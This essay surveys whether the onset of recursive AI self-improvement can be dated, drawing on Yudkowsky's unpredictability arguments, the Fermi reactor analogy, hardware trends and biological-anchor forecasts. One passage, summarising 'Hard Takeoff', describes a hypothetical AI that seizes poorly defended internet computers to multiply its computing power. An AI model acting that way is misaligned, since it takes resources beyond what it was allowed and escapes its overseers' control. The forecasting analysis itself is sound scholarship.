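# Can the threshold of AI self-improvement be estimated? Hardware trends, software progress and the evidence

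## What recursive self-improvement is and which thresholds are in dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. For decades it was a thought experiment. Leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research and development, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

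Researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict when recursive self-improvement will take hold. One side holds that nobody can, because nobody knows how hard it is to build an AI system able to keep improving AI. Computing hardware gets cheaper and more plentiful along smooth exponential trends, so an analyst can predict with some confidence how much of it a laboratory will own in three years. On this view, though, the obstacle is software, which advances in unpredictable steps when somebody has the right idea. Hardware trends therefore show how fast computing resources are growing, but not how much more progress self-improvement requires.

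The distance matters to anyone who has to prepare, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. Chan and colleagues want governments to start now, partly because some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI systems will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The sceptics' view implies that such a date has no foundation, but if they are wrong, a government that waits for certainty is ignoring useful information. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) quotes and disputes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 prediction that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were "a couple of months away".

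The idea of recursive self-improvement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought that designing the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Modern sceptics make a related point, that it is hard to predict when an advance in understanding will come.

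Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the term's origin unclear but credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with popularizing it and plausibly with coining it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the term to mean an AI that rewrites its own code, and he objected to extending it to humanity's invention of farming or science. Later writers have used it more broadly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. As a result, two people arguing about "the threshold of self-improvement" can have different events in mind.

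### Three thresholds

The least demanding threshold is that AI contributes to its own improvement at all, and AI passed it years ago. Ord lists early cases: in 2016 researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 they used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, which takes up much of the work in such networks. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. This kind of loop is not unusual, since chip engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of computers. The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* contains a thought experiment about how much later the next chip would arrive if Intel's engineers had to work on machines from 1998. The length of that delay measures the strength of the loop, and the dispute is about how strong the loop is for AI.

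Full automation of AI research is a much higher bar. It requires AI systems that can do all the work of improving AI at least as well as human researchers, at equal cost. A system that matches a good researcher at ten times the price does not qualify. Salamon (2011) drew a similar line at the point where an AI becomes better at AI design than the team of programmers who brought it that far. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that some analysts regard full automation as the critical threshold in AI development. Companies could cross this threshold and still employ people, out of habit or because regulators insist. They have not crossed it yet. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete.

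Another threshold is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even with no growth in human researchers or hardware. I. J. Good in effect treated this as a consequence of full automation, but full automation need not lead to it.

Progress can slow down even when AI systems do all the research. Suppose they run on a fixed stock of chips, so that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI labour those chips can run. If ideas get harder to find, and each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, then a first doubling that takes 12 months is followed by one that takes 18 and another that takes 27. It is plausible that ideas get harder to find, since computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers to keep up the same pace. Yudkowsky gave the starker example of an optimising compiler (a program that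 makes other programs run faster) applied to its own code, which gains perhaps 50 per cent in speed once and then never improves again.

Progress can also accelerate while humans are still doing research. If each doubling in the example instead took only one and a half times as much research as the last, the intervals would shrink to 12 months, then nine, then just under seven. A laboratory with a constant thousand researchers would see the same shrinking intervals for as long as each new generation of AI doubled the combined output of those researchers and their AI assistants.

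It is unclear how long that could last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model-building than with others, and show how this could produce what they call a growth spurt. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces the total computation from 100 units to 55. Even if the process needed no computation at all, the total would still be 50, so the spurt ends there unless AI starts to help with the other process.

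"Intelligence explosion", Good's phrase, describes the size of a speed-up. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for growth to infinity in finite time. This is mathematically possible because the shrinking intervals above (12 months, nine, just under seven and so on) never sum to more than 48 months, so in theory an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. Researchers usually expect some limit missing from the equation to slow growth first.

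### Hardware, software and the measures that connect them

Hardware progress means better computing equipment and more of it. Software progress means improvement in everything else that goes into an AI system: algorithms, data, training methods, and the code and procedures of the research itself. A laboratory can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, whereas using a better chip requires factories and data centres that take years to build. For this reason Chan and colleagues, like Forethought, concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone.

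Researchers measure software progress by how much computation it saves. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when half the computation suffices. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by physical computation. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 1,000 chips for a hundred days. A year later, with better methods, it could do the same job in the same time on 500 chips, and it has bought more of the same chips, bringing its total to 3,000. Its physical computation has tripled and its algorithmic efficiency has doubled, so its effective compute has risen sixfold. It can now train as if it had 6,000 chips and last year's methods.

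The real gains have been large. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year on average. This average doesn't show that progress was steady, because two large jumps with little progress between them would produce the same total. The figure also depends on what is measured, and a fuller account would include models' practical abilities and methods that help only at large scale.

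Economists use elasticities to work out whether such gains are self-reinforcing. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers and finds improvements 0.6 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.6. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself when a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1 per cent. Elasticities can also change. For example, AI programmers are less useful to a laboratory that has no spare chips to test their ideas, a limit known as a compute bottleneck.

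Capability is harder to measure, and two measures are most widely used. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Combining them helps because a single benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly every problem in it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person for the model to still complete it at a stated success rate. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Chan and colleagues write that the best systems have gone from completing AI research tasks of seconds in 2023 to completing ones that take experts hours or days.

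Cunningham and colleagues caution that both measures have flaws. Fixing them would still not let us date a threshold, because neither scale specifies a level that corresponds to full automation of AI research, let alone to self-sustaining acceleration. Anyone who extrapolates the trend has to choose that level, and the sceptics say nobody knows what it is.

### What "cannot be estimated" can mean

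The strongest form of the claim is that nobody can attach a probability to any date. On this view, "5 per cent by 2030" and "95 per cent by 2030" are equally baseless. The position has some merit, since an invented number can hide ignorance by looking precise. But it is hard to follow in practice, because a ministry that spends nothing on preparation, or a great deal, acts as though some dates were more likely than others.

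A milder reading is that the threshold can be estimated only within a very wide range. That is still an estimate, and it shows where the uncertainty comes from. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows across the whole process of building a model, 3.5 times a year from Whitfill and colleagues and ten times a year from Ho. If full automation needed a hundredfold gain, a figure invented for illustration, it would be about three years and eight months away at the slower rate and two years at the faster. If the required gain could be anywhere between tenfold and ten-thousandfold, the answer would range from one year to more than seven. Most of that spread comes from not knowing the required gain, so the sceptics are right about the weak point in the forecast, even if they overstate what follows from it.

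The claim may instead be that people will know the date only shortly before it arrives. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many further neutrons each neutron releases on average. The reaction dies away at 0.9994 and grows at 1.0006, so a tiny change in this number can reverse the outcome. An observer who can measure the number as it climbs gets a warning, while one who watches only the heat gets very little. The corresponding number for AI is the strength of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues think that tracking it and extrapolating when it will cross the critical value is arguably the most important empirical task in the field. Much of the necessary data exists only inside AI companies, so a few insiders might see the threshold coming well before any government did.

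Yudkowsky did not believe that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff once it had begun, with all its jumps and bottlenecks. He still predicted that it would be fast, taking weeks or hours. Uncertainty about a takeoff's course is separate from uncertainty about its date, so an argument for one does not establish the other.

There are four competing views on whether the threshold can be estimated. The first is that it is unpredictable because it depends on future insights. The second is that hardware trends can be used to date it, assuming that capable software will follow once computation is abundant enough. Not everyone who believes in an intelligence explosion accepts that assumption, and Muehlhauser (2012) expressly declined to make it. Proponents of the third view hope to estimate the threshold from returns to research, defined as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency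 divided by the growth rate of research effort. The fourth view is that there is no single threshold, because AI takes over research piece by piece.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether software advances in steps. Yudkowsky thought that progress in any one field tended to be choppy, with large insights followed by long stretches of slow improvement. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him publicly at length, compared minds to cities, whose parts depend on one another so closely that they improve best gradually. People also disagree about whether software can keep advancing without more hardware for experiments, how much AI already speeds up AI research, and how much to trust forecasters given the dates they have predicted so far.

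## The view that the threshold cannot be predicted

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest case that nobody can predict when AI will reach the threshold, in blog posts during his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, a 2013 technical report and a 2017 essay. He still expected an intelligence explosion at some point. In the 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he hoped that research could show whether self-improving AI would improve explosively or fizzle out, but he listed the date of an explosion among the things that people would like to know and probably can't.

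His argument comes down to four steps:

1. Nobody knows the design of an AI that can keep improving AI, so nobody knows how many insights are missing or how hard they will be to find.
2. The effort that researchers have already spent does not measure the distance they still have to go.
3. Near a critical point, a small gain can change the outcome completely.
4. Smooth trends in past progress are therefore a poor guide to when AI will reach that point.

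The claim about missing insights is mainly conceptual. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that to know human-level AI is decades away, someone would have to know which insights are missing and how hard each is to obtain. He thought people were unlikely to know that until they had all the insights.

The premise that the design is unknown is empirical, and it has weakened since he wrote. By his account, the heads of AI laboratories in 2017 explained their long timelines by saying that they did not know where to start. Laboratories now have a method that works well enough to write most of their code, and they can list research tasks at which their systems fail, such as the debugging tasks that Chan and colleagues report for GPT-6. Such a list is only a partial inventory of what is missing, because a system that passes every task on it may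 still fail at something nobody thought to test.

A single discovery can also shorten the list of problems left to solve. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, defined an insight as knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, and gave Newton's calculus as an example. Before calculus, anyone who estimated the difficulty of those problems one by one would have got the total badly wrong. Discoveries can also lead to others of a different kind. Yudkowsky argued that farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts, which led to writing. He thought it very difficult to predict which inventions would start such a chain.

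Yudkowsky supported the claim about effort with historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they achieved it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that if the people closest to an invention can be so wrong about it, outsiders will do worse.

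He picked these cases because they are striking, and he conceded that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. He argued that not seeing how to do something feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. This undermines forecasts based on an expert's sense of difficulty, but it is a weaker objection to forecasts based on something else, such as a measured rate of progress.

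His second reason to distrust the sense of difficulty was that tools improve. He asked on Twitter how many years ago the whole research community could do with neural networks only what a single computer science graduate could now do in a week. The most common answer was five. This is weak evidence, since he did not know the credentials of the people who replied. But if the answer is roughly right, researchers who judge the future by how hard this year's work feels will overestimate the time remaining. It would also give forecasters a rate of progress to work with, which weakens the claim that they have no basis for a prediction.

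### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's main illustration of a critical point is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one, and its critical value is 1. Each new layer of bricks raised *k* because a neutron then had more chances to hit a uranium atom before escaping.

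The first self-sustaining reaction had a *k* of only 1.0006, but small differences in *k* have large effects over many generations. After 10,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons would become about 400,000 with a *k* of 1.0006, but only about two would remain with a *k* of 0.9994. Yudkowsky remarked that Fermi would have put students in Chicago in danger if he had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

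How fast the reaction grows depends on the length of a generation as well as on *k*. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in the pile came late, from the decay of fission products. The rest, called prompt neutrons, came at once but had a *k* of only 0.9946 on their own, so the delay in the late neutrons limited how fast the reaction could grow. Its intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold. If the prompt neutrons alone had had a *k* of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same rise would have taken 1.4 seconds.

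Yudkowsky applied this distinction to AI. If an AI had to wait for new chip factories before it could build on its gains, people would have time to react. He called an AI "prompt critical" if it could build on its gains quickly, by rewriting its own software or getting hold of more existing machines.

### How Fermi predicted the critical point

The pile is an odd example of unpredictability, because Fermi predicted what it would do. He had calculated that it would become critical between layers 56 and 57. His team added layer 57 with neutron-absorbing rods in place to suppress the reaction, and on 2 December they pulled out the last rod in stages. At 10:37 a.m. Fermi had it withdrawn about half-way and pointed to where the rising trace on the graph would level off. It levelled off there a few minutes later. The team pulled the rod out a little further several times, and each time the trace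 rose and flattened. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the trace would keep climbing, which it did.

A threshold like this can be detected before it is reached. Below the critical point, a stray neutron starts a chain that dies out after producing 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, counting the first. That is ten neutrons when *k* is 0.9, a hundred when it is 0.99 and a thousand when it is 0.999. The steady reading on a neutron counter therefore climbs as *k* approaches 1, and its reciprocal falls towards zero.

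In an invented example, the counter shows 100, 125, 167 and 250 after four successive layers. The readings are accelerating, but the critical point is hard to tell from them. Their reciprocals, 0.010, 0.008, 0.006 and 0.004, fall by the same amount each time and will reach zero two layers later. An experimenter who knows that the reciprocal reaches zero at the critical point can therefore predict the critical layer, as long as each layer adds about as much to *k* as the one before.

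One reader made a similar point in the comments on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, noting that Fermi has a powerful model and a precise prediction in the story, while someone without the model sees no reason why layer 57 should differ from layer 56. The reader thought this put Hanson, who was arguing from a model of economic growth, closer to Fermi's position than Yudkowsky was. Another commenter disagreed, because Fermi's mechanism produced exact predictions that he could check, whereas Hanson was drawing a rough line through a few historical events.

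By 2013 Yudkowsky had added a footnote saying that he intended no argument by analogy. He also explained that Fermi could be so exact because he understood uranium atoms and neutrons, whereas nobody has a comparable grasp of how hard it is to improve a thinking program. That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the claim conditional on having no quantity like *k* to measure, and that can change within three years. In 1939 Fermi doubted that the threshold existed at all, but by 1942 he knew what determined *k* and could say which layer would cross the threshold.

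### Whether AI research has a multiplication factor

Yudkowsky raised this question in 2008 and was doubtful. He argued that discoveries, unlike neutrons, differ from one another and have no common unit in which to count them, and that nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore did not expect a self-improving AI to grow at a smooth, calculable rate like the pile's. But he allowed that if improvements triggered further improvements regularly enough, an observer could ignore the details and ask about the average multiplication factor.

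Something close to that average might be observable. The AI-attributable speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would if AI did none of the research. In a very simple model, human researchers correspond to the stray neutrons, and each improvement they make lets AI find *k* further improvements of the same size. The speed-up is then 1/(1 − *k*), the same formula as before. A laboratory that is 1.25 times faster because of AI has a *k* of 0.2, and one that is twice as fast has a *k* of 0.5. If the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 1.67 and then to 2.5 in successive years, its reciprocal, 1 − *k*, would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and then to 0.4. At that rate, it would reach zero two years after the last reading.

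This method is not yet a sound basis for dating the threshold. Researchers disagree about how large the speed-up is, and the model assumes that improvements are equal in size, although Yudkowsky points out that they differ. It also assumes that *k* rises in even steps. Fermi could estimate the effect of each layer from the one before because his bricks were much alike. In AI, a new training method might raise *k* from 0.5 to above 1 between two measurements.

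"Hard Takeoff", a 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), describes another way the trend could break. An AI running on a thousand processors calculates that the changes it plans will take fifty years. To an observer it looks stuck. It then takes over a large number of poorly defended computers on the internet. If this gave it a thousand times as much computing power, and if it could divide the work perfectly, the changes would take 18 days. Nobody could have predicted this from the AI's past progress alone, but an estimate of how much computing power it could take over would have given some warning. The example is therefore a stronger argument against relying on one trend than against forecasting.

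In the same post, Yudkowsky considered whether general intelligence might have a critical threshold, since humans accomplish so much more than chimpanzees even though the two share most of their DNA. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lines separated long enough ago for many adaptations to have built up. *Why AI may not foom* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, adds that evolution could change brain size, the density of neurons and much else at the same time, while an AI with no access to new hardware can change only its software.

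The reply also objects that the pile gives no timescale for AI, and the arithmetic supports this. With a *k* of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,156 generations, however long a generation lasts. If one generation of AI improvements took a month, doubling would take 96 years. Ord likewise argues that whether growth becomes explosive depends mainly on the generation time, which is how long one turn of the feedback loop takes. He expects the fastest phase to end once that time can fall no further. Knowing that AI had passed a critical point would therefore not be enough to tell how soon anyone would notice.

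Yudkowsky thought AI was unlikely to end up in the narrow range between stagnation and explosion. He argued that a process that feeds its output back into itself should either peter out or blow up, and that only an exactly tuned law of diminishing returns would produce growth at a pace people could follow. The same LessWrong reply points out that bank balances and rabbit populations also feed back into themselves, yet can grow slowly enough for people to understand and control. The simplest equation for such growth allows any rate. Yudkowsky was describing many linked processes rather than a single one like a bank account, but he gave no calculation to show that moderate rates were rare.

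The economists' elasticity, which has a critical value of 1, is a better-defined candidate for AI's *k*. If analysts could measure it regularly and show that it changed gradually, they could predict the threshold in roughly the way Fermi did.

### Smoke without an alarm

Even a good measurement might not settle the matter in public. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. The students were checking one another's faces while trying to look calm themselves.

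A fire alarm solves this problem, even though most alarms are false, because everyone learns at the same time that they can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky claimed that AI will never provide such a moment. There will be signs, like smoke under a door, but people will always be able to dispute them. If he is right, a government that plans to act once everyone agrees the threshold is near will wait indefinitely.

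This argument is about how people respond to evidence, and people who think the threshold can be forecast could accept it too. In practice, it makes unpredictability a reason to start early. Yudkowsky borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spacecraft due to land in thirty years, nobody would suggest putting off all thought about it until the aliens were closer.

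### Resistance to improvement

The unknown quantity in this debate is a system's resistance to improvement, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called its recalcitrance in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the rate of improvement as the design effort applied to the system divided by its recalcitrance. If a laboratory doubles its effort while recalcitrance also doubles, the system improves no faster than before.

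To apply the formula, analysts can count researchers and chips and estimate how much AI adds to both, but they can learn the recalcitrance of the next improvement only by making that improvement. *Why AI may not foom* contains a very similar equation, in which the rate of software improvement is the product of the software's present quality, the hardware available and the ease of finding further improvements, which is roughly the inverse of recalcitrance. The post compares uncertainty about this ease to not knowing whether an efficient algorithm exists for some task, where the answer is already fixed but nobody has worked it out.

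Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes three scenarios that amount to different guesses about recalcitrance. In the one he called an intelligence fizzle, recalcitrance rises so steeply that returns grow only with the logarithm of the work done. A million units of work would then yield a gain of six (in base-ten logarithms). Adding those six units back into the work would raise the gain only to 6.0000026, so the feedback has almost no effect. In this scenario, people could build AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it was not worth the money.

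His middle case, intelligence combustion, is modeled on the world economy, where many clever people reinvest what they discover. For many decades the economy has grown roughly exponentially, without collapsing or exploding. AI would gradually raise the growth rate as it took over more of the work. The economy's doubling time might eventually fall to between a month and a year, a figure Yudkowsky took from Hanson.

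The evidence for an intelligence explosion comes from human evolution, where later gains in intelligence do not seem to have needed exponentially more selection than earlier ones. Unlike humans, an AI could also reinvest its gains in a larger and faster brain. Yudkowsky leaned towards this view. All three arguments start from real observations, about search problems, economic growth and fossils, but they reach conflicting conclusions because each assumes that AI will resemble a different thing. None of these observations measures the recalcitrance of AI research. Data on that research would be more relevant, but very little existed in 2013.

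### Ignorance as a probability

The standard reply to Yudkowsky is that forecasters can still make an estimate, even if it is a wide one. They can spread probability over every level of difficulty that seems possible, work out the date each level implies, and update as the years go by.

Suppose again that full automation needs a gain of between tenfold and ten-thousandfold. If each factor of ten is equally likely and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold is one to four years away, with a median of two and a half. These numbers are invented, but the method is coherent and gives a ministry a range of dates to plan around. It is also useful because the forecast can be publicly tested, since the assumptions were mistaken if four years pass without full automation.

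The reply is that the forecast mostly reflects those assumptions. At the start, no measurement favours an upper limit of ten-thousandfold over one of ten-billionfold, yet the higher limit would move the median from two and a half years to five and a half. Forecasters using the two limits would not converge quickly, either. After three years without success, the one using the ten-thousandfold limit would be certain that the threshold lay within the next year, while the other would put the chance at one in seven.

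The same thing happens in a more detailed calculation in *Why AI may not foom*, where the estimated speed of self-improvement depends largely on a guess about when the AI arrives. The paper assumes that an AI matches the whole community of AI researchers in 2080, the median guess in a 2011 survey of the forum's readers. Counting from 2000, there would have been 80 years of research by then. The AI would add one year's worth of research per year to that stock, a return of about 1.25 per cent, and its software would take more than fifty years to double in quality. If the AI arrived in 2030 instead, the same method would give a return of 3.3 per cent and a doubling time of about 21 years.

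Surveys of experts can have the same weakness. Yudkowsky cited one, published by Grace and colleagues in 2017, of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance of it within 121 years. Others, chosen at random, were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply, and they gave an even chance of it within 44 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the second estimate should not be 77 years shorter than the first. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people who are asked for a number will give one even if they have no basis for it.

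Yudkowsky had seen something similar at a conference, where most of a panel of prominent researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun in a sentence refers to. Scores stood at 50 to 60 per cent, and the panellist did not expect them to reach 80 or 90 per cent in two years. A breakthrough came a few months later, though scores still fell short of 80 per cent. Yudkowsky argued that people who struggle to say what AI will be unable to do in two years should not be confident about what it will be unable to do in ten.

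Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. The panellist had left a sensible margin, and the prediction was still holding when Yudkowsky wrote, with a year to go. A single benchmark is also harder to forecast than an average over many, because surprises partly cancel out in an average. Yudkowsky accepted that confident predictions were sometimes possible over one or two years, and that people inside the leading project might be able to predict further ahead than anyone else.

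The rejoinder is strongest against forecasts in which the required gain is a guess. A forecaster could answer it by tying that gain to something real and measurable, so that the upper limit no longer depends on personal judgment. The human brain is the obvious candidate, and several researchers have used it, although Yudkowsky rejects their results too.

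## The view that hardware trends can date the threshold

Forecasters who date the threshold from hardware trends need to know how fast available computation is growing and how much the threshold requires. They have decades of data on the growth. They have usually estimated the requirement from the human brain, and most of the dispute is about whether the brain is a valid basis for that estimate.

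### Why hardware progress is smooth

The best-known hardware trend is Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth of about 41 per cent a year stayed steady for nearly half a century.

One reason is that engineers knew the next step was to make transistors smaller. If every transistor is about 30 per cent shorter and narrower, twice as many fit into the same area. Smaller transistors also run faster, use less power and make each computation cheaper (Farmer and Lafond, *How predictable is technological progress?*, 2015).

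The industry also treated the next doubling as a research target, and for years companies published joint roadmaps so that chip designers and equipment makers could prepare for the same step at the same time. A new factory takes years to build and longer to pay for itself, so companies commit to much of their future output well in advance.

Averaging smooths the trend further. A new generation of chips combines many small improvements in materials, manufacturing and design. Suppose there are a hundred independent improvements with the same expected size, and each has a standard deviation equal to that size. The total then has a standard deviation of only 10 per cent of its expected size, because improvements that are larger than expected offset those that are smaller.

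Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper measured research effort by dividing the combined research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. Depending on which spending they counted, research productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 352 from 1971 to 2014. If it fell 18-fold, a research effort the size of 1971's would have needed 36 years to double chip density by 2014, instead of two. A forecast that extends Moore's law therefore assumes that companies will keep increasing their research spending.

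### How well such trends predict

Exponential improvement also occurs outside computing. The price of solar modules, for example, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Researchers have tested two general laws on such data. Under the first, which extends Moore's law to other technologies, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Under the second, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft, they fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

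*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It fitted each law to the data up to a past date and checked its forecasts against later data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

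The results are so close because production tends to grow exponentially too. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20 per cent, costs also fall by 20 per cent every two years, and nobody can tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. If production is responsible, as Wright proposed, a boom in orders for AI chips should make the cost of computation fall faster, and a slump should slow the decline. Past data offer little help in testing this, because annual production of the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied rarely fell by much.

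Farmer and Lafond calculated how large the errors in such forecasts tend to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Over 38 years of data for transistors, the average fall was 0.50 in natural logarithms, or about 39 per cent a year, and the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.24. After ten years, the expected fall in cost is about 150-fold. Because the shocks partly cancel, their combined standard deviation over that period is √10 times 0.24, or 0.76. This is equivalent to roughly a factor of two in cost, or a year and a half of progress at the average pace.

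Forecasters have to estimate the average pace from limited data, and good years tend to follow good years, both of which make the error larger. Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for both. With the transistor figures, it gives a typical error of about two years when forecasting, ten years ahead, the date at which transistors will reach a given price, which is more accurate than most technology forecasts that far ahead.

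These results apply to technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Their forecasts also cover only unit costs. A law of this kind can predict when a laboratory can afford a certain amount of computation, but not what an AI trained with that computation can do.

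### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Laboratories can gain computation by buying more chips as well as from falling prices. By estimates from early 2025, a dollar bought 35 to 60 per cent more computation each year, while leading companies raised their annual spending about 2.5-fold. Together, these rates imply that physical computation grew between 3.4-fold and 4-fold a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a rate of 3.6-fold, using figures from Epoch AI that also allow for longer training runs.

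Most of that growth came from bigger budgets, which follow no equivalent of Moore's law. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown, by taking a larger share of it. It expects this to continue through 2026, but within a few years the leading laboratories may have such a large share that their computing power can grow only as fast as total production.

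Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it had to grow 2.5-fold a year to keep up the pace, it would pass $15 trillion in three years, around half the annual output of the United States. The smooth exponential in the sceptics' claim therefore describes the price of computation well, but the quantity of computation depends on how long investors are willing to pay for this expansion.

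### From computation to a date

Forecasters turn these trends into a date by estimating how much computation the threshold requires and calculating how many years of growth it would take to reach that amount.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec estimated how much computation the retina performs, since scientists understood it better than other parts of the brain, and scaled that up to 10 trillion operations per second for a whole brain. He then extended the hardware trend to predict that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would appear at around the same time. Supercomputers were that fast by 2010, but there was still no human-level AI.

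In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 quadrillion operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote that the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself far beyond human level was 2020.

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but developers first have to train one, and training takes far more. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to account for training in a 2020 report. She estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain and how much computation it would take to train, which depended partly on whether the network had to learn from tasks lasting seconds or years. She also considered other biological quantities, including all the computation animal brains have performed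 over evolution. These were her "biological anchors", and she took a weighted average of the results.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, given trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms. This gave a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier article on Astral Codex Ten. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Full automation of AI research might come years earlier, so even a perfect forecast of transformative AI would not date it.

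Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model added a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of the research and so speeds up its own improvement. This moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Davidson also estimated how much additional effective compute it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected this transition to take about three years, with AI far beyond human ability within another year.

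### What the retrospectives found

The dates Cotra and Davidson predicted for their thresholds are still in the future, but some of the inputs to their forecasts can already be checked. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that both came close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computation, which is impressive for forecasts made before most of the data-centre boom. They missed the trend towards longer training runs and badly underestimated software progress. They expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI later put the figure at 3.0.

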